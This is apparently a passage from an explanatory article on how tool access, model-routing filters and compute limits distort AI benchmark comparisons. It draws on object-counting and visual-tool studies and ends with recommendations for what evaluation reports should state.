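*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% when the filters diverted responses to the older Opus 4.8. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of the tasks involved Opus 4.8. Those tasks may also have been harder, so the 5-point difference doesn't measure how much worse Opus 4.8 is.

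Filters that switch some questions to another model can affect comparisons of scores with and without tools, because search queries and code add text that could trigger them. If the filters intervene more often when the model has tools, the two scores come from different mixtures of models. An evaluator can check for this by recording which model answered each question and repeating the comparison on only the questions that the intended model answered both times.

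### Counting objects in pictures

When a question includes an image, a model can make a mistake before it has anything to calculate. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting objects in 1,586 images. For each image, the researchers recorded in advance at least one decoy, a wrong count that the scene suggests. One picture shows six bottles in packaging printed with "24", so the decoy is 24. A model that answers 24 has probably read the number instead of counting the bottles. Similarly, in Ran and colleagues' atmospheric problems, a predicted wrong number revealed framing failures.

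Models answered each question once without a cue and once with a cue about how to count, such as "Ignore numbers written in the image". The cue doesn't give the answer, so if it helps, the model was able to do the count but had framed it badly. A general instruction to count carefully produced at most a fifth of the gain from the right cue, so the cue does more than prompt extra effort.

The researchers tested three models with and without a code interpreter. They used OpenAI's interpreter for GPT-6-sol and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5.

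| Model and tools | Question alone (%) | With cue (%) | Gain from cue (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol, no tools | 27.31 | 46.65 | 19.34 |
| GPT-6-sol, interpreter | 35.72 | 57.65 | 21.93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no tools | 32.91 | 44.88 | 11.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interpreter | 31.75 | 46.20 | 14.45 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, no tools | 28.31 | 47.77 | 19.46 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, agent software with no usable image tool | 21.67 | 41.39 | 19.72 |
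| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, interpreter | 30.00 | 56.63 | 26.63 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, interpreter and SAM3 | 33.61 | 55.72 | 22.11 |

The interpreter raised GPT-6-sol's score by 8.4 points on the plain questions and by 11.0 points on the questions with the cue. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose by little more than a point in one condition and fell by little more than a point in the other. Both changes are within the 1.93 points that Zhang and colleagues treat as noise between two runs.

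GPT-6-sol got 64% of the plain questions wrong even with the interpreter. Adding the cue lowered the error rate by a net 22 points, plausibly by correcting framing failures, but 42% of the answers were still wrong with both.

A program can't correct many of these errors because it counts whatever the model identifies as an object. If the model mistakes a reflection for a second bottle, or misses three apples in a pile, the program returns the wrong total without an error message. Code can enlarge or sharpen part of an image, which may help the model see it, but something still has to recognise the objects. On crowded scenes, where the difficulty is telling objects apart, the cue added only 1.7 points on average across six models without tools. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models struggle to see or count the objects rather than to choose how to count them.

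SAM3, a separate model that finds and outlines objects in images, can do some of what code cannot. Adding it to the Qwen agent that already had an interpreter raised the score on plain questions by 3.6 points. The score with the cue fell by 0.9 points, which could be noise. The gain from the cue therefore shrank by 4.5 points overall and by 10.8 points on crowded scenes.

### Why one comparison is not "tool-only"

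Zhang and colleagues do not call the comparison between Qwen without tools and Qwen with an interpreter "tool-only", because the agent software also changed. In the table, Qwen with agent software but no usable image tool scored 6.6 points lower on the plain questions than Qwen by itself. Qwen with an interpreter scored 1.7 points higher than Qwen by itself and 8.3 points higher than the agent with no usable tool. If the two agents were otherwise alike, the 8.3-point difference is the better estimate of what the interpreter contributed, while 1.7 points is what a user would gain by switching from the model by itself to the agent with an interpreter.

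The comparisons for the other two models have a related problem. An interpreter also gives a model more turns and more time to think, which can raise scores even without code. When the researchers let Qwen reason at length without tools, its score on plain questions rose from 12.7% to 27.2%, a larger gain than GPT-6-sol made with its interpreter. An evaluator could control for this by giving the no-tools version the same number of turns and token allowance.

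The gain was also much larger on questions where the agent used the tool than across all the questions where it had access. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.0% by itself and 20.7% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a gain of 1.7 points over the whole set. On the 301 questions where the agent ran calculations both with and without the cue, the gain on the plain versions was 15.6 points. Those questions make up less than a fifth of the set, and the agent chose them itself, so code might not have helped as much on the others.

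The effects may also differ on ordinary pictures, because the researchers kept only images on which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash had all failed. They also ran the interpreter conditions only once. By a rough calculation from their noise figure, chance could change the gain from a cue by about 2.2 points. The gains of 2.6 points for GPT-6-sol and 2.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 are only slightly larger.

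### Whether models use what an image tool returns

A model can call a tool, receive a useful result and then ignore it. Tool-use rates don't reveal this, but an evaluator can test for it by replacing the results. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* with six open models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. They compared each model's accuracy with no tool, with the crops it asked for, and with crops of the same shape taken from random places in the same image. The table gives results for V*, a test of fine details in images.

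| Model | No tool (%) | Requested crops (%) | Random crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

Thyme is the closest of the six to a model with a code interpreter, because it processes images by writing code. Its score rose by 3.0 points with the tool, and by 2.0 points when the crops were random. On another test, MME-RealWorld-Lite, it scored 48.9% without the tool, 55.2% with it and 56.2% with random crops. Most or all of the gain on these tests must therefore have come from something other than the content of the crops. The prompt is one possible source, since the no-tool condition used different instructions.

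The last three models clearly reacted to the crops, but the accuracy they lost overstates how much they normally rely on them. These models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and repeated the request until they ran out of calls. Mini-o3 reached its call limit in 84.8% of the attempts on V*. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at that point, accuracy improved but remained well below the score with the requested crops.

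To avoid these knock-on effects, the researchers also measured individual calls on three of the models. They stopped the model just after a call and calculated *g*, the probability it gave to the correct option minus the probability it gave to the most likely wrong one. They did this once with the real crop and once with a random one, keeping everything before the crop the same. The contribution of the image is then:

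visual evidence gain = *g*(real crop) − *g*(random crop)

For DeepEyes, *g* rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one. The difference, 0.053, is what the image itself contributed, so most of the model's shift towards the right answer would have happened whatever the tool returned. The contribution was almost zero in 81% of DeepEyes's tool calls. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average contribution was 0.198.

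A crop's contribution can be near zero because the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, as it did in 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls. Such a call wastes time, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the image. An evaluator could run the same kind of test with a code interpreter by replacing a program's output with a plausible wrong number and checking whether the model's answer changes.

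### Memory limits can move scores as much as tools

The memory and time available to a program affect what a model can do with an interpreter. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The same Claude model attempted the same tasks in the same harness under six limits on computing resources. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one (*p* < 0.01), a gap not much smaller than Mythos Preview's gain on HLE from all its tools.

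Under the strictest limit, the system stopped a task as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended resources, and failures caused by the computing system affected 5.8% of tasks. Tripling the limit cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, the extra resources cut system failures by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4, so more than 2 points of the gain must have come from tasks that hadn't been crashing. With more memory, the agent could install large libraries and run heavier programs. On one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing several standard data-science libraries. Under a tight limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed.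 The memory limit therefore affects which approach appears more capable.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests software repair, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such tests unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. The same caution applies to small gains from a code interpreter, since a model may write a correct program that fails because it has too little memory to run.

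### Calculators in school mathematics tests

Makers of school tests faced a similar question when calculators became common. In *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995) compared American high-school students who could use a calculator on SAT-style questions with students who couldn't. Calculators raised scores modestly on average but lowered performance on some questions.

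A calculator can also change which skill a question tests. Suppose a pupil has to say which is larger, 5/7 or 7/10. Without a calculator, the pupil has to know how to compare fractions, perhaps by turning them into 50/70 and 49/70. With one, the pupil only has to divide twice and compare 0.714 with 0.7, so a right answer to the same question is weaker evidence that the pupil understands fractions. Evaluators of language models likewise need to check how a tool affects each question before deciding what the score with the tool measures.

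### What a score report should state

The label "with tools" is too vague. Evaluators should report whether the model could run code, search the web or use other programs, and which libraries and sites were available. They should also report whether the prompt or agent software changed between the runs with and without tools, and whether another model answered any of the questions.

The budget should cover reasoning tokens, tool calls, time and memory, both with and without tools. Artificial Analysis publishes some of these figures. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and averaged 44.1 minutes and $26.54 per task. It produced 275 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 72.8 million for similar models. These figures help readers judge the resources behind a score, but they combine tests run with tools and tests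 run without them. Readers would need separate figures for each condition to judge the effect of an interpreter.

The report should then give the share of questions on which the model called each tool, how many questions it answered correctly only with tools, and how many only without them. Publishing the result for every question would let other researchers check these numbers and look for patterns.

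In an invented example, a model answers 560 of 1,000 questions correctly without tools and 600 with Python. The report states that the model had no web access, that both runs had the same token limit, and that the model ran code on 320 questions. With Python, the model correctly answered 70 questions it had missed without tools, but missed 30 it had answered correctly. If it ran code on only 45 of those 70 questions, the other 25 gains can't have come from a program's output. They may have come from chance or a change in the prompt.
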